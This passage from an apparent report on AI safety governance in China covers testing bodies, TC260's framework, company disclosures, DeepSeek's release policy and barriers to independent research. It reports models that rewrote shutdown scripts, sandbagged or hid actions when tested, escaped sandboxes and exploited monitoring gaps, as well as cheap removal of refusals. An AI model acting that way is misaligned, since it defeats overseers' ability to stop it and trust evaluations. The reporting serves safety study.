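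Concordia launched a second version of the platform on 19 July. On 12 August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The earlier indices had risen by at most half over a whole year, so the severalfold increase may partly reflect new tests or a new scale. Running the older models through the new version would show how much of the increase is real. However, models did become much more capable in those months, and the Kimi K3 incident happened at about the same time, so changes in method probably don't explain the whole rise.

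### Models that recognise a test

All of these results depend on models behaving the same way in a test as in use. In June 2026 Neo Research, a safety-testing laboratory in Singapore, published evidence that this assumption is becoming less reliable for Chinese models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the laboratory's founders gave models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu a test developed by Anthropic, in which a model faces a fictional situation that threatens its goals or its continued operation. DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

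In a few months, the Chinese models went from almost never recognising the test to recognising it nearly as often as American ones. Claude 4.5 Opus scored almost 80 per cent. Neo Research attributes the change to the models becoming more capable overall. If so, better models will probably recognise tests even more often.

A model might remark that a test scenario looks invented and still behave exactly as it would have anyway. Scenarios in which somebody threatens to switch off the model are also rather theatrical, and some of the recognition may be due to the testers' poor writing. Still, Clement Neo, one of the founders, is right that a developer's own tests might no longer reflect how a model acts after release. The problem is especially bad in tests for loss of control, because a deceptive model would have most reason to hide the behaviour that testers most want to see.

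Open weights help somewhat, because outside researchers can search a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test, even when its written reasoning doesn't mention it.

### Loss of control in TC260's framework

TC260 has published a version of its AI safety framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Each new version has discussed loss of control more concretely. According to The Straits Times, the committee wrote in 2024 that it could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control. In 2025 it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a new principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

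TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the principle and treats some of the danger as already present. In the preface the committee writes that AI is showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. A separate box describes behaviour that the industry has reported:

- models that refused to stop after a user told them to, and altered or disabled the shutdown script
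- models that noticed an evaluation and then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done
- models that broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores

Neo Research measured this problem in June, and by September it was in an official Chinese document. The committee concludes that such behaviour threatens people's ability to interrupt a model and the validity of safety tests.

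TC260 sorts AI risks into three classes, and parts of loss of control appear in each. Inherent risks include deceiving testers and refusing instructions, alongside biased data and unreliable algorithms. Risks in application include agents that launch cyberattacks on their own initiative. Derivative risks include escape from human control, along with AI's effects on society, culture and the environment. This separation makes some practical sense, because engineers can look for deception in a model today but can't test in a laboratory how a society might lose control of its machines. It also makes it harder to see how deception in a model could lead to that loss of control.

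TC260 calls in general terms for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Its wording is close to that of the Politburo's April 2025 study session. It also calls for research on shared international rules for catastrophic risks. The committee uses *anquan* broadly here too, listing foreign export controls on chips and software among the safety risks to AI's supply chain.

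The framework isn't law, but Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (Hangzhou Net, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). In May 2026, the internet regulator and other agencies issued more specific guidelines on agents. They ask developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, name "operational loss of control" as a risk, and reserve the final decision for the user.

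### Who can make a developer listen?

Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the strongest technical team of these testers, but it also has the most obvious conflict of interest. It trains the InternLM family of language models. Triolo points out in Asia Society's report that it is at once a frontier developer, a government-supported research institution, a commercial operation and a potential judge of its competitors. The laboratory also co-wrote the framework it uses to rate models, and its director chairs the committee's working group on safety standards.

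Triolo also gives the best argument for this arrangement. To test a frontier model properly, testers need to work with intermediate versions from training and with the model's internal activity, and to know how a benchmark can leak into the training data and inflate the score. People learn these things by building models. This argument has limits, because Britain's AI Security Institute and METR, an American nonprofit, do respected work without building frontier models. But both have to rely on developers for access, and a Chinese institute starting from nothing would have to secure that access and recruit engineers.

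Triolo cites no case in which the laboratory favoured its own models. Other researchers can repeat OpenCompass tests, which should discourage crude favouritism, but they can't as easily check judgments such as where to draw a yellow line or which risks to leave out of an update. An outside group could help check these judgments by rating InternLM and its rivals on the same risks and comparing the ranking with the laboratory's.

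The alternatives in China also have conflicts of interest. CAICT belongs to a ministry whose job includes promoting the industry, and it tests companies that volunteer. Concordia builds no frontier models and describes itself as independent, but it works closely with developers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) lists five contributors from Concordia and three from Z.AI, formerly Zhipu. Such cooperation may well persuade a developer to adopt safeguards that it would ignore in a critical report, but it also gives Concordia a reason to be tactful about Z.AI's GLM models.

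The lack of legal power is the more serious problem, because outsiders can repeat a biased test but cannot make up for a missing pre-release test. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand early access to models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's approval. Britain's institute also lacks these powers. Unlike Britain's regulators, though, China's already run security assessments of generative AI models, which focus mainly on content. Adding tests for dangerous capabilities to these assessments should be easier than creating a new procedure.

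In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes combining companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the internet regulator, acknowledges in the same report that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails.

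Chinese standards currently allow developers to commission outside assessments but don't require them to, according to The Straits Times. In ChinAI's summary of his or her views, law professor Zhang Linghan says that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The rules depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on timely reports to the government.

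## What safety work do Chinese AI companies do?

Chinese AI companies publish very little about the safety of their models. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for safety test results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found them for only 3.6% (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026).

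| What SemiAnalysis found | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch (part of the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The other 13 models had some safety disclosure, but SemiAnalysis could not match any result to the specific model. The matching rule is strict but reasonable, since a company's general assurance that it tests its products is weak evidence about the model someone is about to download.

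The count covers only what companies publish, and they may test more. Some of the 813 probably went through the regulators' security assessments, for instance. According to the technology news outlet DIGITIMES, companies avoid publicising risks because a risky model has trouble gaining acceptance from regulators and investors in China. If so, the companies with the most worrying results are the least likely to publish them, and the 31 published results may make Chinese models look safer than they are.

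The total also works out at more than 12 models a month, far more than nine companies could produce as flagships, so many must be small, specialised or slightly revised versions. If only 150 were major releases and all 31 results were for those, the disclosure rate would be about 21 per cent. That is much higher than 3.6 per cent, but still low for the models that matter most.

The nine developers are four large internet companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu) and five start-ups (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun). Their recent decisions are a better guide than a pooled percentage to which group discloses more, because pooling gives far more weight to a company that releases a model every week than to one that releases four a year.

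### Pledges and later steps

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* names DeepSeek, Z.AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei among them. The companies promised to:

- give resources to dedicated safety teams
- test models rigorously, for instance by red-teaming
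- strengthen data security
- secure their software and hardware
- become more transparent and allow outside oversight
- advance research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots

CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on topics such as the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for evaluation, but it could not enforce the pledges. Concordia AI compares the pledges with the commitments that developers, including three Chinese companies, made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, which put more emphasis on defining thresholds for critical risks. Without such a threshold, a company can keep all six pledges and still release a model it has found to be dangerous. Transparency is the easiest pledge to check, and judging by the SemiAnalysis count, that pledge seems to have had little effect.

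Between September and December 2026, at least seven of the nine developers took more specific steps. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column, lists most of them. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, reported ByteDance's step. MiniMax's is described in the state-run Global Times, in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026).

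| Company | Step |
|---|---|
| Z.AI | Reviewed the security of GLM-5.3, then released its weights in stages |
| ByteDance | Reportedly set up a department for AI data and safety |
| Moonshot | Reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Tencent | Published an 81-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Hy4 |
| Alibaba | Added guardrails to its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed |
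| DeepSeek | Commissioned an outside test of V4 Pro and published a risk policy |
| MiniMax | Withheld some of M4's capabilities from the public release |

TechNode reports that ByteDance's department grew out of a data team from 2023 and that its work consists of finding, generating and cleaning data and judging its quality. Better data can make a model safer, but none of that work is directly about dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The department sounds the most substantial because it has the same rank as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Seed, which builds ByteDance's models. The department's head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

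Moonshot and MiniMax may have given up revenue by limiting what they offer customers. MiniMax found that M4 could break modern encryption schemes that nobody had publicly broken before, and could chain software flaws to escape a sandbox and attack the company's own infrastructure. According to Ma, MiniMax strengthened its systems and will offer the restricted capabilities only to a limited number of approved research institutions in China. M4 also found and repaired many serious flaws in widely used open-source code, so the restriction withholds help that would benefit the people who maintain that code.

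Start-ups have mostly changed what they release, while large companies have mostly added documents, filters and departments. Alibaba is a partial exception because it keeps its best model closed, though this also makes commercial sense for a company that sells access to models. Tencent's system card addresses SemiAnalysis's complaint most directly. It includes evaluations of frontier risks by independent testers, which Thorbecke says is a first for a major Chinese AI company.

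### Why open weights raise the stakes

Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a test result that arrives a month after launch is much less useful for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, which the company can still withdraw or filter. The most important figure in SemiAnalysis's count is therefore the nine results that arrived at or before launch.

A chatbot's filters usually run as separate software on the company's servers, so a person who downloads the weights gets the model without them. Any refusals that the developer trained into the model do come with the weights, but removing them can cost little money.

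In *Import AI 454*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises a study that compared Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 with DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers came from several universities, the research centre Constellation and Anthropic's fellowship programme. Kimi K2.5 performed about as well as the two American models on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, but refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. An expert then retrained it in about ten hours with less than $500 of computing power. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 100 per cent to 5 per cent, and it kept nearly all its capabilities. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so independent confirmation would be useful, and anyone with the weights can try to repeat the experiment.

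A test of an open-weight model therefore has to measure what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. Good refusal scores are little reassurance. Releasing weights in stages, as Z.AI did, gives a company some time to find problems before the step it can't reverse, if someone is looking for them and can stop the next stage.

Before DeepSeek had a policy on the misuse of open models, a company paper with chief executive Liang Wenfeng as corresponding author said that sharing models openly "introduces potential risks of misuse". The paper advised developers who build services on open models to adopt their own risk controls, tech360.tv reported. That advice is sensible for honest businesses, but it won't stop criminals who download the model.

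### DeepSeek's conditions for release

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) calls it China's first frontier risk policy designed specifically for open-weight release. It names four risks:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological hazards
- harmful manipulation, such as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale
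- loss of control, including models that copy or improve themselves

DeepSeek judges these risks by a model's capabilities and tendencies, the resources it can use and the setting in which it runs. A model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so is a different case from one that deceives readily, as Liu Xiaojie explains for the financial news outlet Yicai in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). DeepSeek's evaluations therefore cover what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well the safeguards work, according to Ifeng's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

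DeepSeek will approve hosted access and the release of weights separately, so it may approve a model for its website but not for download. Before releasing any weights, it will test the model without the guardrails that protect the hosted service. It will also compare the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones to place it in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
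|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | Red-line analysis that documents a sufficient safety margin, and approval by the committee |

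TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that the tiers apply to each risk area separately, so a model with mediocre overall scores could still be L3 for biology. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous capability.

Comparing a model with its competitors makes sense because a model weaker than one already free to download probably adds little danger. But the standard loosens whenever any developer publishes a stronger model. Suppose the best open-weight model completes 50 of 100 tasks in a virology test and DeepSeek's new model completes 55. The new model is L2 and needs a red-line analysis. A month later, a competitor releases a model that completes 60. DeepSeek's unchanged model is now L1 and can be released under the ordinary procedure. If several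 developers reason this way, one careless release could loosen the standard for all of them. Extending the red-line analysis to L1 models would close this gap.

The ethics committee also has a weakness, because its members include people whose job is to release products. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that it will have at least seven members from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate a model to be independent of those that manage its release, which should protect the testers, but this committee weighs their findings and invites outside experts only when it thinks it needs them.

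Outsiders will struggle to check the committee's decisions. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgment without fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses. Future model cards will have to state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it decided to publish. This improves on the silence that SemiAnalysis found, but readers won't see most of the evidence. Liu Xiaojie also questions whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

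Holding back weights can harm safety research too. DeepSeek argues that open weights let outsiders inspect a model and let defenders run it on their own computers. Hosted access is a poor substitute for weights at a university laboratory in Nairobi or Jakarta. MiniMax's arrangement is even narrower, since only institutions in China can apply for the restricted capabilities. Withholding the weights of the most dangerous models is probably still justified, but a company could reduce the harm to research by giving vetted foreign researchers secure access.

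### An outside test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

About a week before DeepSeek published its policy, Concordia AI released an evaluation of V4 Pro 0813, the open-weight flagship DeepSeek had launched on 13 August. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that the two sides settled the fee beforehand and kept it the same whatever the tests found, and that DeepSeek neither vetted Concordia's conclusions nor changed or blocked any of them.

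The tests covered cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, they were black-box tests, in which testers see only a model's inputs and outputs. In one set of scenarios, the model could alter the script that would shut it down. Without added guardrails, it did so in 40 per cent of the relevant cases. ChinaTechNews reports that the rate was 12 per cent with DeepSeek's filters active.

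In the rest of the evaluation, Concordia found only a "limited capacity" for self-replication or deceiving the model's creators, and substantial safety improvements over the April version, according to Crónica Viva's Spanish-language report *DeepSeek pagó una evaluación externa* (2026). The shutdown result comes from scripted scenarios, so it does not mean that V4 Pro resists two in five attempts to switch it off in ordinary use. But the higher figure is more relevant to anyone who downloads the model, because the download doesn't include the filters that bring the rate down to 12 per cent.

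Tests by the Chinese group Fangcun AI had similar results, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (October 2026). DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, but it could still disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

Concordia's black-box tests can't reveal whether a model privately recognised a scenario as a test, as a version of V4 Pro had done in Neo Research's tests. Concordia's evaluation also appeared about 15 weeks after DeepSeek released the model, too late to affect the release decision. The new policy requires DeepSeek to do its own tests before release, but the published conditions don't require it to commission an outside evaluation.

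### Compliance or research?

Visitors to the July 2026 World AI Conference, writing for Asia Society, described safety work at Chinese developers as compliance rather than research. According to an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Chinese companies neither tested new frontier models for dangerous capabilities before deployment nor followed published safety policies.

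Some of the evidence fits the visitors' description. The 2024 pledges came from an industry body close to a ministry, and CAICT collected the answers. The work of ByteDance's department resembles the data and content work that Chinese platforms have done for years. Even the newer steps may be early compliance. Chinese officials have announced plans for legislation on the whole life cycle of AI, and a company that already has a policy will find a new law easier to follow.

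The strongest evidence against the claim comes from steps that had a downside for the company and that no known Chinese rule requires. Moonshot made a product less capable at some tasks, MiniMax withheld abilities it could have advertised, and DeepSeek paid for a test that led to an embarrassing headline. All of this happened after the July conference, so the visitors may have been right at the time.

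The claim was also about research, for which there is less evidence than for release decisions. In early 2025, researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy showed that a debate between two strong models can help a weaker model learn to supervise them. Researchers at the social media company Xiaohongshu and the Chinese Academy of Sciences studied whether people can oversee AI more capable than themselves by judging critiques of its critiques instead of its answers. This was often easier and more accurate for people, but current models struggled to criticise their own work in the same way. Concordia AI describes both papers, and its October 2026 newsletter also covered DeepSeek's work on reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing the task.

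Chinese companies do some alignment research, but a few papers don't show that it is a priority. Figures for the staff and computing power each company gives to safety would be better evidence, and a company could publish them without revealing anything dangerous. Another good sign would be a company changing a release because of its own researchers' findings. MiniMax's M4 is the clearest case so far, since the company discovered the attacks during its own evaluations and training and then restricted the public version.

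## What holds independent safety research back in China?

Most Chinese safety researchers work for a university, a state-backed laboratory or an AI developer. Few work anywhere that could publish findings all three would dislike. The main obstacles to independent research are funding, career prospects, the law on non-profits, limits on public criticism and restrictions on working with foreigners. These obstacles reinforce each other. For example, a group that can't register has trouble accepting a grant, and a researcher without a grant needs an employer.

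### Money

The Chinese state can move money into AI very quickly. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, the year of the national AI plan. Some of the money came from government venture capital funds, which officials had been creating at an average of 238 a year. But venture funds need companies that can grow, so they might back a firm that sells content filters but probably not three people who want to spend two years studying whether models deceive their testers.

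State grants to universities and laboratories are a more likely source of funding, but nobody seems to have published a total for safety research. Shanghai AI Laboratory's budget would reveal little about safety spending, because the laboratory's main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024). CnAISDA still had no budget in October 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

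Company safety budgets are just as obscure. Companies also buy tests from outsiders, as DeepSeek did from Concordia AI, but Nick Corvino argues in his October essay that commercial safety providers depend on customers willing to pay. A developer has much less reason to pay for a study of whether the whole industry is moving too fast than for a test of its own model.

General donation figures are a poor guide to funding for AI safety research in China. According to EconoTimes, *Giving China 2024*, by a Tsinghua University institute and the data firm Yishan, estimates that Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023. Of this, 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion) went to scientific research, but that covers every science, and the estimate doesn't separate out AI safety.

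The published total for science money does not show how much goes to safety. The share could be 1 per cent, or about $20 million a year, which is twice the average budget of one of the new AI governance institutes. It could also be 0.01 per cent, or about $200,000, enough to pay two to four researchers at the salaries proposed in the 2023 forum post. Even a figure for safety would not show how much went to independent researchers, because it would include both gifts to university laboratories and grants to small groups outside them.

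Companies gave 77 per cent of the total and individuals 22 per cent, whereas in the United States individuals give the most. American safety research was first funded by a few wealthy people who were free to back an odd idea. A company's donation committee is less likely to back one, particularly if the research might embarrass a business partner or a ministry.

### Careers

Most of the key safety research groups that Concordia counted are at universities. A university post provides a salary, students and a legally recognized institution to work in, and it lets a researcher work on problems no customer would pay to solve. But these posts are limited, and a new PhD who doesn't get one will find few established safety jobs outside the companies.

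The companies also compete for the same people. *AI Safety in China: Part 2* (2023), a sequel to the forum post, puts starting pay for the best machine-learning graduates of top Chinese universities at $100,000 or more, a figure its writer only vaguely remembered. It gives about $30,000 for competent graduates whom a Western company might hire, and puts Chinese pay at 50 to 100 per cent of American pay. These are one person's guesses from before the recent boom, and there is no comparable figure for safety jobs. They suggest that hiring strong researchers for independent work would require close to an American salary.

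Little public evidence shows how Chinese universities weigh safety work in promotion. Safety papers probably count like any other papers, but other useful safety work may count for less. Suppose one lecturer publishes four conference papers on jailbreaks, while another spends two years building a secure test of whether AI models can replicate themselves and gives the results privately to a regulator. A committee that counts papers and citations will promote the first lecturer. British and American universities have similar incentives, but a researcher there can leave for a non-profit such as METR, which values work like the second lecturer's.

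AI governance researchers are even less independent of the state than technical researchers. The university departments and think tanks that employ them are typically state-backed and may deal directly with particular government departments, according to *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from the British careers charity 80,000 Hours.

The clearest sign of change is inside companies. The 2024 pledges included resources for dedicated safety teams, and ByteDance's new department should create some jobs, though these safety careers are not independent.

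### Non-profit law and foreign money

Foreign donors could fill the gap, but China's Overseas NGO Law, in force since 2017, makes this difficult. A foreign non-profit must either register a representative office in China or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner, as EconoTimes explains. Money for a temporary activity has to pass through the partner's bank account and be accounted for separately. A non-profit that does neither may not run or finance activities in China.

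Suppose a foundation in California wants to pay three researchers in Hangzhou to test whether Chinese models hide their abilities. It has no office in China, so it can't send them the money directly. It needs a partner, perhaps a university, willing to put its name to a foreign-funded study of Chinese companies. The university would gain little and take on most of the political risk. If it agrees, the researchers get their money but depend on an institution that can stop the project.

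Chinese donors face fewer formalities, but Chinese charities also have political duties. A 2023 amendment to the Charity Law requires charitable work to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party. This would create difficulties for a charity that campaigned against the government's AI policy, but it doesn't rule out research on loss of control over AI, a danger that the Party's own journal has now described. Corvino traces the growth of modern Chinese charity to the aftermath of the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, so donors have also had little time to become interested in speculative research.

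Concordia has partly avoided these problems by operating as a social enterprise, which can charge for its work. Other groups could do the same, but they would need customers. The law shows no sign of loosening, and the 2023 amendment suggests it is getting stricter.

### What researchers can criticise

Chinese people appear far more relaxed about AI than Americans do. In a KPMG survey, 69 per cent of respondents in China thought its benefits outweighed its risks, against 35 per cent in the United States. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes much of this calm to government control. Since 2012 the government has dismantled independent organisations and imprisoned human rights lawyers, so few groups remain that could turn private worries into public pressure.

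The limits on independent safety research depend heavily on its subject. Most of the cases below come from Wang. The others come from Concordia's monitor and a blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, which Zhang (2026) partly translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

| Subject | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of Chinese models | Concordia's risk monitor | Stays online in Chinese and English |
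| Jobs | A court ruled that a company could not fire a man because AI had taken over his job | People discussed it widely |
| The AI race | Liu wrote that he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race" | The post went viral |
| Foreign AI tools | Articles urged the government to allow them | Censors removed them |
| State surveillance | Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan criticised big-data surveillance and a national online identity system | Authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account |

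Liu's post illustrates where censorship limits public discussion of AI in China. He wrote freely about superhuman AI and about companies racing to destroy their own employees' careers, but he broke off when he compared a future of abundance to communism, saying that he might not get past the censors. He also criticized Anthropic harshly, which is safer in China than criticizing a Chinese ministry.

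Most technical safety research falls on the permitted side. The Cognitive Revolution points out that Concordia has published unflattering comparisons of Chinese and American models without apparent difficulty. Concordia's ranking matches that of Adam Gleave, whose American non-profit FAR.AI tests how easily people can break a model's safeguards. Both rank OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as the safest and Chinese models below Google's and xAI's. Chinese researchers can therefore report that a company's model is easy to misuse, but studying how the state might misuse one is much riskier. Many Western researchers consider state misuse a catastrophic risk in its own right.

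Political control also affects how safety teams spend their time. According to the China Media Project, which analyses Chinese media and official language, a standard that the internet regulator released in March 2025 requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. Developers must also guard against 31 risks, of which violations of "core socialist values" come first. Some of the others match international standards, but sample questions associated with the standard treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the 2024 safety pledges contributed to the standard, as did two scientists who had co-written a paper on international AI safety.

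What people can say about large companies depends on the government's current attitude to those companies. Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which China's leaders favour growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten control when they feel strong. Between 2020 and 2022, the authorities fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and halted Ant Group's stock market listing. After ChatGPT appeared, they wanted the same companies to catch up. A critical report on a large developer might have pleased officials in 2021 but annoyed them in 2023, which makes it hard to plan a career around such work.

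### Access or freedom to publish

Experts who work within these limits can influence the rules. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft measures on generative AI that required all training data and output to be true, accurate, objective and diverse, a standard no developer could have met. Chinese scholars proposed specific changes at roundtables and in articles, and the final version in July included many of them. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, discusses this process in an interview that ChinAI recommends.

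Lao Dongyan is also a law professor at a university with excellent government connections, but she objected to a policy's purpose, whereas the scholars of 2023 offered to make a policy work. Insiders get a hearing partly by accepting a rule's purpose and arguing about its details. They can still be somewhat candid, as Zhang Linghan was when she publicly remarked on the missing red-teaming requirement.

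The 2023 case is weaker evidence of experts' influence than it first seems, because Baidu and other companies were quietly lobbying for similar changes and the government badly wanted economic growth. A case in which experts persuaded officials to impose a safety requirement that large developers opposed would be a better test, but there is no well-documented example yet.

An outsider has the opposite problem. Gleave can publish any result about a Chinese model, but no Chinese official has to read it. Concordia has some freedom to publish and some access, since it releases critical scores and also works with developers, but it has to be careful to keep both. Freedom to publish is probably worth more when officials have not yet noticed a risk, because somebody has to establish the problem before anyone can regulate it. Access matters more once officials accept the problem and are deciding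 how to respond.

### Foreign ties

Working with foreigners could give Chinese researchers money, ideas and some protection from local pressure, but the Chinese and US governments have both made it harder. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology covered by export rules. Z.AI, Huawei and SenseTime face these restrictions. In March 2025 the department added BAAI, a month after BAAI appeared as a member of CnAISDA.

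A listing doesn't bar Americans from writing papers with colleagues at BAAI, and export rules generally exempt published research. But safety work often involves unpublished models and test software, and a cautious university lawyer may advise against the whole project. The 80,000 Hours guide warns that working for a listed company could later make it harder to get an American security clearance or join sensitive projects with American partners. Chinese experts told Asia Society's visitors to the July 2026 conference that export controls and listings had replaced tariffs as their main grievance. The goodwill gesture they requested most was removing organisations from the list.

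Travel to and from China is difficult for researchers. According to 80,000 Hours, American authorities now scrutinize Chinese researchers' backgrounds more closely, and Britain has required security vetting for Chinese postgraduates in AI since 2020. In China, studying abroad for more than six months can disqualify people from certain public-sector jobs. China also imposed sanctions in 2021 on the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on the country. It eased entry slightly in October 2025, when it launched the K visa to attract foreign scientists and engineers.

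Suspicion between China and the United States may hold back safety research as much as the formal rules do. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's rise. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering". *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China. Researchers in either country who argue for restraint can therefore be accused of serving the other side.

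Some joint work has survived. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* counts five meetings since October 2023 of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brought together leading Chinese and American researchers. It also describes a shared glossary of AI terms in national security, last updated in January 2026, and suggests that such modest work lasts because it is useful to each side at home. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Officials who need technical advice for those talks now have a reason to tolerate contact between researchers.

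### Can the state build a field faster than donors?

One counterargument is that China may not need independent researchers or philanthropists. In the early 2000s, donors in the United States were paying a few people to think about loss of control of AI, and the field there stayed tiny for more than a decade. The Chinese field grew much faster, mostly in universities and state-backed laboratories.

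The comparison overstates how much state backing helped. Chinese researchers entered the field after the main problems and many of the methods had been published, partly thanks to Western donors, and when there were powerful models to test. Safety research also grew quickly in the West during those years. The state funds many of the Chinese institutions, but it is unclear how much of that money it intended for safety.

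State backing does have advantages. It can be steadier than philanthropy. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to Western safety funding if the leading AI companies lost most of their value, since their employees, the OpenAI Foundation and other large donors all have much of their wealth in AI. A Chinese university department would probably survive such a crash. The state can also give researchers computing power and legal authority, which no donor can.

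Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* finds that Beijing still lacks an evaluator of frontier AI with clear authority, and that responsibility is spread over many ministries and networks. President Xi Jinping's appearance at the World AI Conference in July 2026 may change that. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* thinks it could lead either to more technical safety research or to tighter regulation of the industry.

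State backing can probably produce a large field quickly, especially for problems that officials already recognise, but it is less suited to finding problems that officials or favoured companies would rather not hear about. In Britain, the government pays for the AI Security Institute, while researchers at universities and charities remain free to criticise both the institute and the government. China could get some of the benefit of this mix without changing its political system, for instance by giving university groups multi-year grants for testing frontier models and a guaranteed right to publish the results.

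## How is moral reasoning about AI developed in China and other non-Western cultures?

Philosophers, ethics committees and AI developers make different kinds of moral judgements about AI. Philosophers argue about what people and machines owe one another. Committees decide whether a research project may go ahead. Developers choose the values a model will express, within any limits their government sets.

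Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to build a talking companion for old people who live alone. A philosopher might ask whether a son may rely on a machine to keep his mother company. The ethics committee would ask whether the companion is safe and protects its users' privacy. The developer has to decide what the companion will say when a user asks why her son never visits, or what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989. A country can do one of these jobs well and the others badly. There is little public evidence, for instance, that Chinese philosophers have much say in how Chinese companies train their models.

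### A Confucian argument from roles

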